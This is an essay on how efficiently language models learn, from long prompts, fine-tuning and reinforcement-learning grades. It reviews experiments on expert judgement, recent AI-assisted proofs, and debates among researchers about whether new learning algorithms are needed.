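Keeping everything in the prompt takes a lot of computation and memory. In ordinary attention, each token is compared with all the earlier ones, so a prompt of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons per head. That is 5 billion for 100,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. The model also has to keep the keys and values in memory while it answers. In his interview with Patel, Amodei said that models already learn very well within a million tokens, and that the only obstacle to longer contexts is the difficulty of running them.

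Other evidence suggests that models don't use all of a long prompt equally well. Lampinen and colleagues gave the model only an eighth of the documents in their largest datasets, partly because longer prompts caused interference. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also made the model much worse at using the full dataset. Models can also favour the most recent label in a prompt. Gao and Gao found about two dozen attention heads that counteract this preference, and removing them left the model biased towards the most recent label.

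### Moving what was learned into the parameters

One way to keep what a model learns from a prompt is to have it write out its conclusions and then fine-tune it on them. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase and reverse individual sentences, and draw conclusions by combining a document with the rest of the dataset. Fine-tuning on this text as well as the original raised the score on celebrity reversals nearly to the level reached by learning from the prompt, and did better than the prompt on several other tests. The method adds the reversed sentences to the training data, so it works around the reversal curse without changing how the model learns from a sentence.

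*SIEVE* (2026) also aims to move written knowledge into a model's parameters. For Kalamang, it breaks the reference material into smaller units, such as individual grammar rules, groups of word translations and example sentences.

Changing a model's parameters can damage abilities it already had. Šnajdr and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on translations from several little-documented languages, including four varieties of the Swiss language Romansh. Every training prompt included reference material. They compared training the model to imitate correct translations with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model's own attempts based on their chrF score. The table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the languages in each group.

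| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four trained Romansh varieties, no reference material | 21.5 | 46.4 | 30.5 |
| Same varieties, with reference material | 34.1 | 60.2 | 51.6 |
| Five unfamiliar languages, no reference material | 13.4 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| Same five languages, with reference material | 18.3 | 9.2 | 26.8 |

Imitation stored much more Romansh in the parameters, but it halved the model's score on unfamiliar languages when reference material was available. Without that material the score barely changed, which suggests that training mainly harmed the model's ability to use the prompt. But those scores were around 13, which may be too low to reveal a loss of stored knowledge. With the material, Kalamang's score rose slightly, from 25.6 to 28.6, while the average for the other four languages fell from 16.5 to 4.4.

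The model retained less Romansh from reinforcement learning but became better at using reference material for new languages. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast in their mathematics experiments, where imitation harmed unrelated abilities far more than reinforcement learning did. Neither result gives a general rate of forgetting, which would depend on the method, the amount of training and the abilities tested.

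*Cartridges* (2025) trains a "cartridge", a compact substitute that the model loads in place of a long text. The model's parameters stay fixed, so it keeps everything it learned earlier, but the new knowledge is available only when the right cartridge is loaded.

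## Expert judgement and what it takes to train it

A model can learn a rule or a word list from a prompt, but experts usually develop their judgement over years of seeing cases and finding out how they ended. Pretraining gives a model far more cases than any expert sees, though only as text. Researchers can test how much judgement this produces by having models answer immediately, with no further training for the task.

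### Predicting the results of experiments

The clearest early test was BrainBench, from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each of 200 abstracts from a neuroscience journal, changing the result but keeping the background and methods the same. For example, an increase in brain activity might become a decrease. The task was to pick the real abstract in each pair.

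The researchers measured how well each model predicted the text of the two versions and counted the version with the lower loss per token as its choice. The models wrote no reasoning. They averaged 81.4 percent, while the 171 neuroscientists who took the test averaged 63.4 percent, or 66.2 percent when only the answers from people with the most expertise on each item counted. Guessing would score 50 percent.

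This ability came from pretraining. Models fine-tuned for conversation did worse than the base models they started from, and models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. When the models were given only the altered sentences, their scores fell sharply, so they had been using the background and methods. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because a small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers that excluded the test items also beat the experts.

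But picking a real abstract over an edited copy is easier than predicting a result. Scientists write the background of an abstract after they know how the experiment ended, so it may hint at the answer, and an edit can leave traces in the wording. The models also seem to have judged differently from people. The correlation in which items were hard was 0.75 between models, but only 0.15 between models and people. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench, which suggests that they relied on statistical patterns that don't depend on following an argument from start to finish.

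### Judging which research ideas will work

Pretraining alone has not been enough to teach models to judge research ideas. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training, and had models predict which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. At least one idea in each test pair was newer than the model's training data.

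Even with a tool that searched earlier papers, GPT-4.1 scored only about 52 percent, and the reasoning model o3 did about as well. To score on a pair, a model had to choose correctly with the two ideas in either order, so random guessing would have scored 25 percent. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs raised its score to 77 percent. The same fine-tuning raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45.0 to 53.7 percent, so the examples helped much more when the model already knew more.

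Human experts found the task hard. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, and five of them judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per judgement. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent). Choosing the best expert on each topic after seeing the results raised that to 27 (60.0 percent), and the fine-tuned model got 29 right (64.4 percent). The model clearly did better than the majority but beat the best experts by only two pairs.

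A paper's own method usually beats the older ones it is compared with, so a model could score well by picking the newer idea. But Wen and colleagues found that the model's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. The model still scored 63.6 percent on ideas from 35 unpublished projects.

A much smaller model can learn a similar skill. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,600 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It scored 77.1 percent on new pairs, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model had scored well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so part of its gain probably came from learning to give a usable answer. The training and test ideas also came from the same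 leaderboards and years, which makes the task easier than predicting the future.

Written reasoning did not help in either study. Wen and colleagues' model scored 48 percent when they fine-tuned it on its own explanations and 77 percent when they fine-tuned it on outcomes alone. Mule and colleagues' best reasoning version scored 71.35 percent, about 6 points below the version that answered directly. Explanations from a model that can't yet do the task are often wrong, which may account for the first result. Luo and colleagues suggest another reason, that some predictions depend on many weak signals rather than a chain of deductions.

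Mule and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models approached the accuracy of crowds of human forecasters in predicting real-world events. A crowd is harder to match than a single expert because individual errors partly cancel out.

### Demonstrations, rubrics and repeated attempts

Post-training can use three kinds of expert material. A demonstration is a finished piece of work, such as a contract review, for the model to imitate. A rubric is a marking scheme for work that has no single right answer. For a contract review, it might give three points for finding the clause that lets a lender cancel the loan, two for the correct deadline, and zero for the whole review if the review cites a law that doesn't exist. Another model usually marks the work. The third kind is a task with an automatic check, such as a program that must pass a set of tests.

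In reinforcement learning, the rubric or the check supplies the scores. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.25. The update then makes each passing attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each failing one less likely, with a weight of 0.25. The expert who wrote the problem doesn't have to show how to solve it, but the model gets very little information from each attempt.

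### How much one grade tells a model

The information in a pass-or-fail grade depends on how predictable it is. If an attempt passes with probability p, the grade carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

which is at most 1 bit, when p is one half. For comparison, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a token of text carries about 3 bits for a model well into pretraining. A page of 500 words is about 667 tokens, or 2,000 bits.

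| Chance that an attempt passes | Bits per grade | Grades that carry as much as one page |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 4,300 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 25,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 175,000 |

The difference per token is even larger, because the model may write for a long time before it gets a grade. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the model receives at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than from text. If it takes a million tokens, which is plausible for the hardest tasks according to the essay, the model receives 3 million times less.

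Whole training runs therefore contain little information. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes a run with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that is 320,000 bits, or 160 pages of text. The same calculation gives 5.3 million bits, or about 2,700 pages, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning.

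But the comparison overstates how much a model can learn from the page of text, because learning can't remove the unpredictable part of the loss, which is 2.6 bits per token in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit. If that figure applied here, only a few hundred of the page's 2,000 bits would be learnable, and most of those would be unrelated to the skill a developer wants to teach.

The information in a grade, by contrast, is all about the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author labels speculative, argues that this is why reinforcement learning can produce large gains in as few as ten steps. The essay reports that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well, despite providing far more bits, because most of those bits concern incidental wording. Hou and colleagues' results count somewhat against this, since imitation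 matched reinforcement learning when both used the same number of attempts.

The best evidence that a few bits can be enough comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze a model with 7.6 billion parameters and trained only 13 added numbers, which take up 26 bytes, as much as 26 typed characters. Reinforcement learning on competition mathematics raised the model's average on six tests from 40.3 to 50.1 percent. Training all the parameters raised it to 55.2 percent. Such small updates did much less with imitation. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, training 13 parameters gave 83 percent with imitation and 91 percent with reinforcement learning.

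A method for solving competition problems can't fit into 26 bytes, so the model must already have had most of the skill. The training seems to have made it use that skill more consistently. Morris and colleagues note that the pretraining data for this family of models may have included similar problems, which would make the effect unusually strong.

Pass-or-fail grades may teach a model nothing if it lacks the skill being graded. In one experiment in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), a small model had to name the category a word belongs to. With credit only for exact answers, its reward stayed at about zero for 100,000 attempts. With partial credit for answers close in meaning to those of a larger model, its average reward rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The model was learning, but the partial-credit reward doesn't show how many answers were exactly right,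 because it measures closeness in meaning.

Rubrics help for the same reason. Twenty yes-or-no criteria can carry up to 20 bits. If the update uses only the total score, which has 21 possible values, the limit is 4.4 bits. That is still several times more than a single pass or fail, if the marker is accurate.

### Whether each skill needs hundreds of experts

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel claims that every skill takes at least hundreds of experts to train. As evidence, he cites job listings from data companies seeking people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic merger reviews, and many other specialists. The data industry earns billions of dollars a year. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, cites Mechanize, a company that builds tasks for reinforcement learning. One engineer there spends a week on each training environment,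 which targets a single failure seen in a leading model. At that rate, a hundred engineers would produce about 5,000 environments a year.

This is good evidence of what developers buy, but in experiments that report how much data a skill took, the amounts are much smaller, at least for some skills. Morris and colleagues cite one study in which 1,000 worked examples were enough to teach a model to reason by imitation, and another in which reinforcement learning worked with a single example under certain conditions. An expert who wrote five examples a day could produce 1,000 in 200 working days. Wen and colleagues' model learned to compare research ideas from 6,000 pairs that a program had extracted from published papers, so no expert had to write a rubric or explain a judgement.

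Patel also says that models make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, where a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Published training runs use fewer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes 16 attempts per question at each step, Thinking Machines Lab used 32, and Morris and colleagues made 4 attempts in each of three passes through GSM8K. Hard tasks may well need more, since a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts needs 69 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. The leading developers don't publish their numbers, so Patel could be right about their models.

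So the claim is too strong as a general rule about what models need. But mathematics and the comparison of research ideas are favourable cases, because pretraining covers both well and both have a large public record of outcomes. Wen and colleagues hired no one to write their training examples, but they relied on experiments that thousands of researchers had already run. Merger reviews are different because law firms keep their drafts private, and published documents don't show which earlier versions a partner rejected. In such fields, developers may have to pay experts mainly to create the kind of record that mathematics and AI research already have.

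A model trained on one lawyer's work might learn that lawyer's habits, so hiring many experts can also help even when one could supply enough examples. Researchers could separate the effect of the number of experts from that of the number of examples by training models on, say, 2,000 examples drawn from one, ten or a hundred experts, and testing each model on work for clients that none of the experts had served. They could then vary the total number of examples. Without such an experiment, nobody knows how many experts a skill like merger review requires.

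### What the full combination has achieved

When developers combine pretraining, reinforcement learning and long computation, the results in mathematics go far beyond quick judgement. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check with a second, independently written program, which also found no errors.

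In August, Anthropic had asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis, and it produced a new result about primes instead. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude's result seemed to provide one. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, which quoted him, said the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. The proof came about three months later.

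In October, two companies' models overturned a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The assumption concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, and most researchers believed that any method would need exponentially many. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a subexponential method, with a proof in Lean. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), Anthropic credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm without human intervention.

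These results refute the idea that a system trained in this way can only repeat what experts already know. They don't tell us how good the models' intuition is, because a reliable check lets a system succeed with poor intuition. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1 percent chance of being right. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right is

1 − 0.99^k

which is 95 percent for 300 attempts. If a program can recognise the correct one, the system solves the problem 95 percent of the time. Without a check, it has to pick an attempt blindly and is right 1 percent of the time. In practice, no amount of blind guessing would produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the models must have had good judgement about which approaches to try. But the proof doesn't show how much came from judgement and how much from search.

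These results also don't show how little data would have been enough. Anthropic has not published how many mathematical texts, problems or attempts were used to train the models. A model with very poor sample efficiency could still find a proof after enormous amounts of training.

Models have come to need less computation for the same result. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that in April 2025 o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. One explanation is that later training lets a model produce directly what an earlier one had to reach through intermediate steps. The newer model may also need fewer tokens because it is larger or just less wordy.

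Models have improved quickly at ordinary work too. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent when it announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. People judge the work, so models have also improved in fields without automatic checks. This progress is still consistent with Patel's account, because a developer could have reached the same score by hiring experts in each type of project.

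### Where answers are hard to check

Few fields have a checker as reliable as Lean. Even programming is only partly checkable. Reed cites a finding about SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software: the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted. Code can pass every test and still be hard to read or change, and training a model on the tests does not penalize this.

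The problem grows as outcomes take longer to appear or become less clear. A model can learn to predict which of two research ideas will score higher, because benchmarks can settle that. There is no such test for which question was worth asking, and two good scientists may still disagree about it after ten years. A rubric can record one expert's opinion, but the model then learns to satisfy the rubric, including any mistakes in it.

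People have the same difficulty. Experts' low scores on BrainBench and on research ideas suggest that long experience gives researchers only a limited ability to predict outcomes when results are noisy and they see only a few of their own each year. A model trained on thousands of results has an advantage there, but a smaller one in fields where nobody records the outcomes.

Amodei answers that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that can't be checked. The experiments on mathematics training support this only in part. The Oxford Martin essay predicts less transfer as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen, so a better model was usually better at all of them. Reinforcement learning concentrates on the tasks a developer selects, so the essay predicts large gains on those and smaller gains elsewhere.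 Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen since the essay appeared, which suggests that the gains have been fairly wide, but this could be due to transfer or to developers selecting more tasks.

### Practice that data efficiency can't replace

Reed makes a stronger argument, which would hold even for a perfectly efficient learner. He writes that for most work, the training text contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the task. Code is an exception because the text is the work. A model can write well about strategy in the board game Dominion and still play it badly. Similarly, there is no public archive of how people close a funding round or negotiate with an armed group. Learning more from each example doesn't help if the relevant examples don't exist.

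Reed gives two reasons why simulation would fall short as a substitute for real practice. First, a model's results in a simulation don't show whether it is getting better at the real task or only at the simulation. Second, some information doesn't exist until somebody acts. For example, how much customers will pay for a new product depends on choices they haven't made yet, so the only way to find out is to offer it to them. He concludes that even fully automated AI research wouldn't quickly produce expertise in every field, because models would still have to practise on real tasks.

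The argument is convincing about learning in isolation, but having no record of a task doesn't mean having no relevant data. A new manager has never run that particular team, but other experience carries over. GPT-6 Astra had to play the ARC-AGI-3 games to learn them, as Reed would expect, but it didn't need much practice.

Whether a model can become competent through practice therefore depends on its sample efficiency. No company will let a model practise on 10,000 negotiations, but a single client could provide ten in a month. Reed replies that developers couldn't design a model that learns from so few without a varied set of real problems to test it on. That may be true, but they already have some, including the paid projects their models now do.

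Efficient learning helps least where each result takes a long time. A company can run a thousand copies of a model at once and pool what they learn more thoroughly than any human profession can. But if a treatment takes five years to show whether it prevents a disease, all thousand copies must wait five years for the first result before they can use it to choose a better treatment to try.

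## Whether new learning algorithms are needed

Almost everyone accepts that people learn from less data than language models do. Researchers disagree about whether scaling up today's training methods can succeed anyway, or whether someone must first find a better learning algorithm.

### The case for present methods

Dario Amodei calls the difference a genuine puzzle but guesses that it "probably doesn't matter". He told Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei*, that his view has hardly changed since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he argued that clever new techniques matter little compared with seven basic ingredients. The first four are computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. The fifth is an objective that a model can keep improving on at any scale, such as predicting text or reaching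 a goal. The last two keep the arithmetic of training stable.

His evidence is that both main stages of training, pretraining and reinforcement learning, still improve models as they are scaled up. After reinforcement learning, scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise with the logarithm of training time. He is about 90 percent confident of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He also has a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it will take only one to three years.

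But on a logarithmic curve, if ten times as much training adds 10 points to a score, adding 30 points takes 1,000 times as much. The trend can hold for years and training can still become unaffordable before the score reaches the goal, so a better algorithm could matter even if scaling never stops working.

Patel's own objection was that employees get better at a job over months. He thinks models might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from transcripts, but he still pays people to do it because he can't coach a model the way he coaches a person. Amodei answered that a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model can start work once the code is in its prompt. Patel replied that code is unusual because so much of what a programmer needs to know is already written down, while his audience's tastes mostly aren't. Amodei expects a model to work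 out those tastes from past interviews, the history of edits, public reactions and the staff's answers to its questions. That would be a demanding test of in-context learning.

Patel also makes the best economic argument for tolerating inefficient learning. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he imagines a person who has to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, but a developer can train one such model and use it everywhere. Suppose it costs $10 million to teach a model a skill. Over a billion sessions, that is one cent per session. If only one company needs the skill and uses it 1,000 times, the cost is $10,000 per session. The argument therefore works only for common tasks. Patel thinks many jobs include a lot of rare work, and he would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than today.

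### Whether models generalise worse than people

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence, expects less from scale. In November 2025, he told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said that models did very well on hard tests, yet a model might introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He suspects that developers choose reinforcement-learning tasks that resemble the tests, and that the resulting skill doesn't carry over far to other tasks.

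Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises the techniques. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and then generate more.

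The comparison is a good reason not to infer broad ability from a contest score, but it doesn't explain why the second student learned so quickly. When Patel asked, Sutskever said that such students have "it". They may also have spent years on mathematics and puzzles, in which case the 100 hours were only the last part of a much longer education.

Sutskever has a better argument that people learn by a superior method. Evolution could explain why they learn to see and move so easily, since their ancestors did both for hundreds of millions of years, but it had no time to prepare them for mathematics or programming. Because people learn these reliably too, he infers that they may have "better machine learning, period". But people invented mathematics, and they presumably kept the notation and methods that human brains could learn. They may learn it using abilities that evolved for other purposes,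 such as language and spatial reasoning. So the argument counts against detailed innate knowledge of mathematics, but people could still have evolved a general prior that happens to suit it.

Sutskever grants that 100 times more scale would make a difference but doesn't believe it would transform everything. The Chinchilla formula, with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, predicts that 100 times the compute, divided equally between model size and data, would lower the loss of a model like Chinchilla from 1.97 to 1.89. That removes more than half of the avoidable loss, but no formula predicts which abilities would come with it, so the calculation can't settle whether Sutskever is right.

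Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, have risen steeply since the interview. This is evidence against the more pessimistic reading of Sutskever's view, that models are good only at tests, although developers may have trained on more kinds of work. But Sutskever predicted that present methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and one year of fast progress can't show how far they will go.

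Outsiders have had little chance to judge his alternative. He told Patel that he had opinions about the missing principle but couldn't discuss them freely. According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), SSI had published no research in its first two years.

### Learning that never stops

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote "The Bitter Lesson", which Amodei considers basically the same as his own hypothesis, but Sutton rejects the way companies now build AI. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab, and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) sets out their reasoning. They start from a "big world hypothesis", that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Anything an agent knows is therefore an approximation, which it has to keep correcting from its own experience. Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter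 of intelligence.

The premise is hard to deny, but a model can adapt without changing its parameters while it works. It can read current documents, use its prompt, and be retrained periodically. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games without changing any parameters. Long jobs are more difficult, because an agent that reads and writes 50 tokens a second fills a million-token prompt in under six hours and then has to discard or summarise what it has learned. Sutton and Javed's case is therefore stronger for work that lasts months than for work that lasts an afternoon.

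They also call synthetic data "a big mistake", because a simulator is simpler than the world. That is too strong as a general rule, since the synthetic documents made by Yang, Zhang and colleagues gave nearly half the benefit of having much more real text.

### A simpler algorithm in the brain

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks the human brain proves that a much better learning algorithm exists. He regards the cortex as a roughly uniform learning system that starts with random connections. Its design has to fit in the genome, so it can't be very complicated, yet people with the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. He argues that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which limits them to roughly what people already know. He concludes that they will level off and that a different kind of AI will overtake them.

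In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes revives an old scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. He guesses that a system with human ability and speed would need about as much computing power as "one consumer gaming GPU" provides, even for training from scratch.

Later results have weakened the claim about imitation. Models trained with reinforcement learning have now proved theorems that no person had proved, so existing knowledge does not limit them where a program can check the answer, though it might elsewhere. The argument from the genome holds up better, but it shows only that a compact algorithm exists, not that anyone is close to finding it. Inventions also tend to have weaker early versions, which competitors notice and improve. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs with such large profits are rare, but he cites wheeled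 suitcases as an idea that could have come many years earlier.

Byrnes's hardware estimate depends on how much computation a brain does. A rough figure for a human lifetime is 3 × 10^23 operations. A graphics card doing 10^14 useful operations a second would take 95 years to do that many, so he must be assuming a far lower figure. Even the higher figure is only about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, by the rule C ≈ 6ND.

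### Whether text is the wrong thing to predict

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and left Meta to found AMI Labs, thinks language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He said language models excel at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, but most information about the real world is much harder to predict. He therefore wants to build world models, which learn how the world works and predict what an action will lead to.

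*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that next-token training rewards correct predictions but doesn't require a model to plan or to understand causes. A model may appear to do both and still fail when a task is long or its circumstances change.

*From Tokens to States* (2026) replies that this confuses a model's output with its internal representation. Networks trained only on lists of moves in Othello or chess develop an internal representation of the board, because tracking the position helps them predict the next move. So predicting sequences can produce a world model even though the training objective doesn't explicitly require one. Board games are a favourable case because the moves completely determine an exact position, whereas ordinary text, such as a recipe, records far less about the situation it describes.

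Driving is a weaker example than it looks, because Waymo and Tesla already train their systems inside learned simulators of the road. The lack of a world model therefore doesn't fully explain any remaining gap between those systems and a teenage driver.

At the end of October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted results that Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, presented as possible proof that size doesn't make a language model good. Their method, JEPA, trains a network to use one view of something to predict an internal representation of another view, rather than every word or pixel. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) measures how closely a text model's representations match those of a vision model. A JEPA with 109 million parameters, trained on the text accompanying 940 million web images, scored 0.184, while the best language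 model tested, with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.154. In November, *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) reported that a JEPA of the same size, trained on Wikipedia, also did better on this measure than language models with up to 284 billion parameters.

This is an impressive reduction in size, but it was shown on only one narrow measure. Matching a vision model more closely doesn't enable a network to write a program or answer a legal question. *Platonic Reasoning* answers questions by passing descriptions to an ordinary language model, so for now the method complements language models more than it replaces them.

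### World models that plan

The best results for world models come from games. EfficientZero V2 (Wang and colleagues, 2024) learns to predict how each action will change the game. Before acting, it simulates several possible moves and uses most of its computation on the promising ones. It also re-evaluates old experience with its latest model, so it can learn more than once from the same event.

Researchers tested it on a set of Atari games with a limit of 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. They scored each game as

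(agent − random play) / (human − random play)

so that 0 means random play and 1 matches the human baseline. EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43, with a median of 1.29. The gap between the two figures shows that a few very high scores raised the average. It still did badly in some games where rewards are rare and a player has to explore for a long time, which is where people's prior knowledge gives them an advantage.

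Dreamer 4, from Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), learned to simulate Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play. It then practised entirely inside that simulation and became the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training. It clearly outperformed earlier agents that had used 100 times as much data. The model kept most of its ability to predict what an action would do even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included keyboard and mouse actions. That could matter for robots, because video is plentiful but records of actions are scarce.

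Even so, 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work, and all of it went into one game. An earlier version, DreamerV3, handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings, but it trained a separate network for each.

Researchers have also tried using a language model as the world model. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a 33-billion-parameter model that predicted the results of its possible steps and planned better than GPT-4 did with ordinary written reasoning. The predictions became much less accurate as the simulated sequences grew longer. If each simulated step is right 99 percent of the time, a sequence of 100 steps is entirely right 37 percent of the time, and a sequence of 500 steps less than 1 percent.

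None of these systems is nearly as broad as a language model. One reason may be that developers have had little need for learned simulators in programming, where running the real program takes less compute and is more accurate. World models are likely to help most where real practice is slow, dangerous or expensive, but those areas also have the least data for building them.

### Value functions

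Sutskever's most concrete suggestion is a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a grade, and the same grade then applies to every step. A value function V gives an earlier signal after each step:

signal = reward + V(new situation) − V(old situation)

Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of finding a proof when it chooses an approach. After 1,000 steps, it discovers an obstacle that cuts the chance to 5 percent. There has been no reward yet, so the signal is the change in that chance, 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25. Training can discourage the approach without waiting for the attempt to fail. Chess players do something similar when they regret losing a piece long before they lose the game.

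Patel objected that DeepSeek had found it hard to judge unfinished attempts, since a programmer may follow a wrong idea, go back and still succeed. Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". But he conceded that developers can do anything without a value function that they can do with one, only more slowly.

So value functions can speed up learning, but they don't fix poor generalisation. They also have to learn their estimates, usually from the same final grades. Dreamer and other game-playing systems already use value functions, so those systems' results are partly evidence that value functions help, but neither Sutskever nor Patel gave a figure for how much they would speed up learning in a language model.

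### Continual learning

A model that learns on the job has to change its parameters without damaging what it already knows. In Šnajdr and colleagues' translation experiments, imitation training damaged the model's existing knowledge. Reinforcement learning did not, but it taught the model less of the new languages.

Sutton says that such forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly replaces little-used units in a network with new ones. The algorithm is mainly meant to prevent a different problem, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn new things. Success at that would not show that the same ideas can protect the knowledge in a large language model.

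Amodei thinks longer prompts may achieve much of what continual learning is meant to, and in February he said Anthropic had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. In August, 机器之心 repeated a rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough, though the person who passed it on said it was unverified. Of the proposals, continual learning has the most support among these researchers but the least published evidence at the scale of a leading model.

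### What a new algorithm would be needed for

Some of the disagreement comes from having different goals in mind. Amodei, Patel and Sutskever largely agree that present methods are enough to make valuable products. Amodei expects trillions of dollars in revenue without continual learning. Sutskever thinks companies could earn "stupendous revenue" even after their approach stalls, though perhaps little profit.

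They differ more on what would count as finished, and a system could meet Amodei's standard years before it met Sutskever's or Byrnes's. Sutskever points out that no person can do every job, because people know little at first and learn the job they take. He would like to build something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, which companies could then send off to become a programmer or a doctor. Amodei is content with a model that already knows the job when it starts. Byrnes wants an AI that can found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

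Automated AI research lies between these goals, and the disagreement about it is factual. Patel writes that the AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. If that works, present methods only have to produce a system that can discover an efficient learner.

### Whether automated researchers could find it

AI research suits today's models unusually well because the literature is large and public, experiments run on computers, and the loss on held-out text gives an automatic score. Entrants in the NanoGPT Slowrun lowered the record loss by proposing changes, testing them and keeping what worked, and a program could do the same. Wen and colleagues found that models can also learn to judge ideas before anyone tests them.

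A discovery might not need enormous computers either. Sutskever recalls that AlexNet, which set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64.

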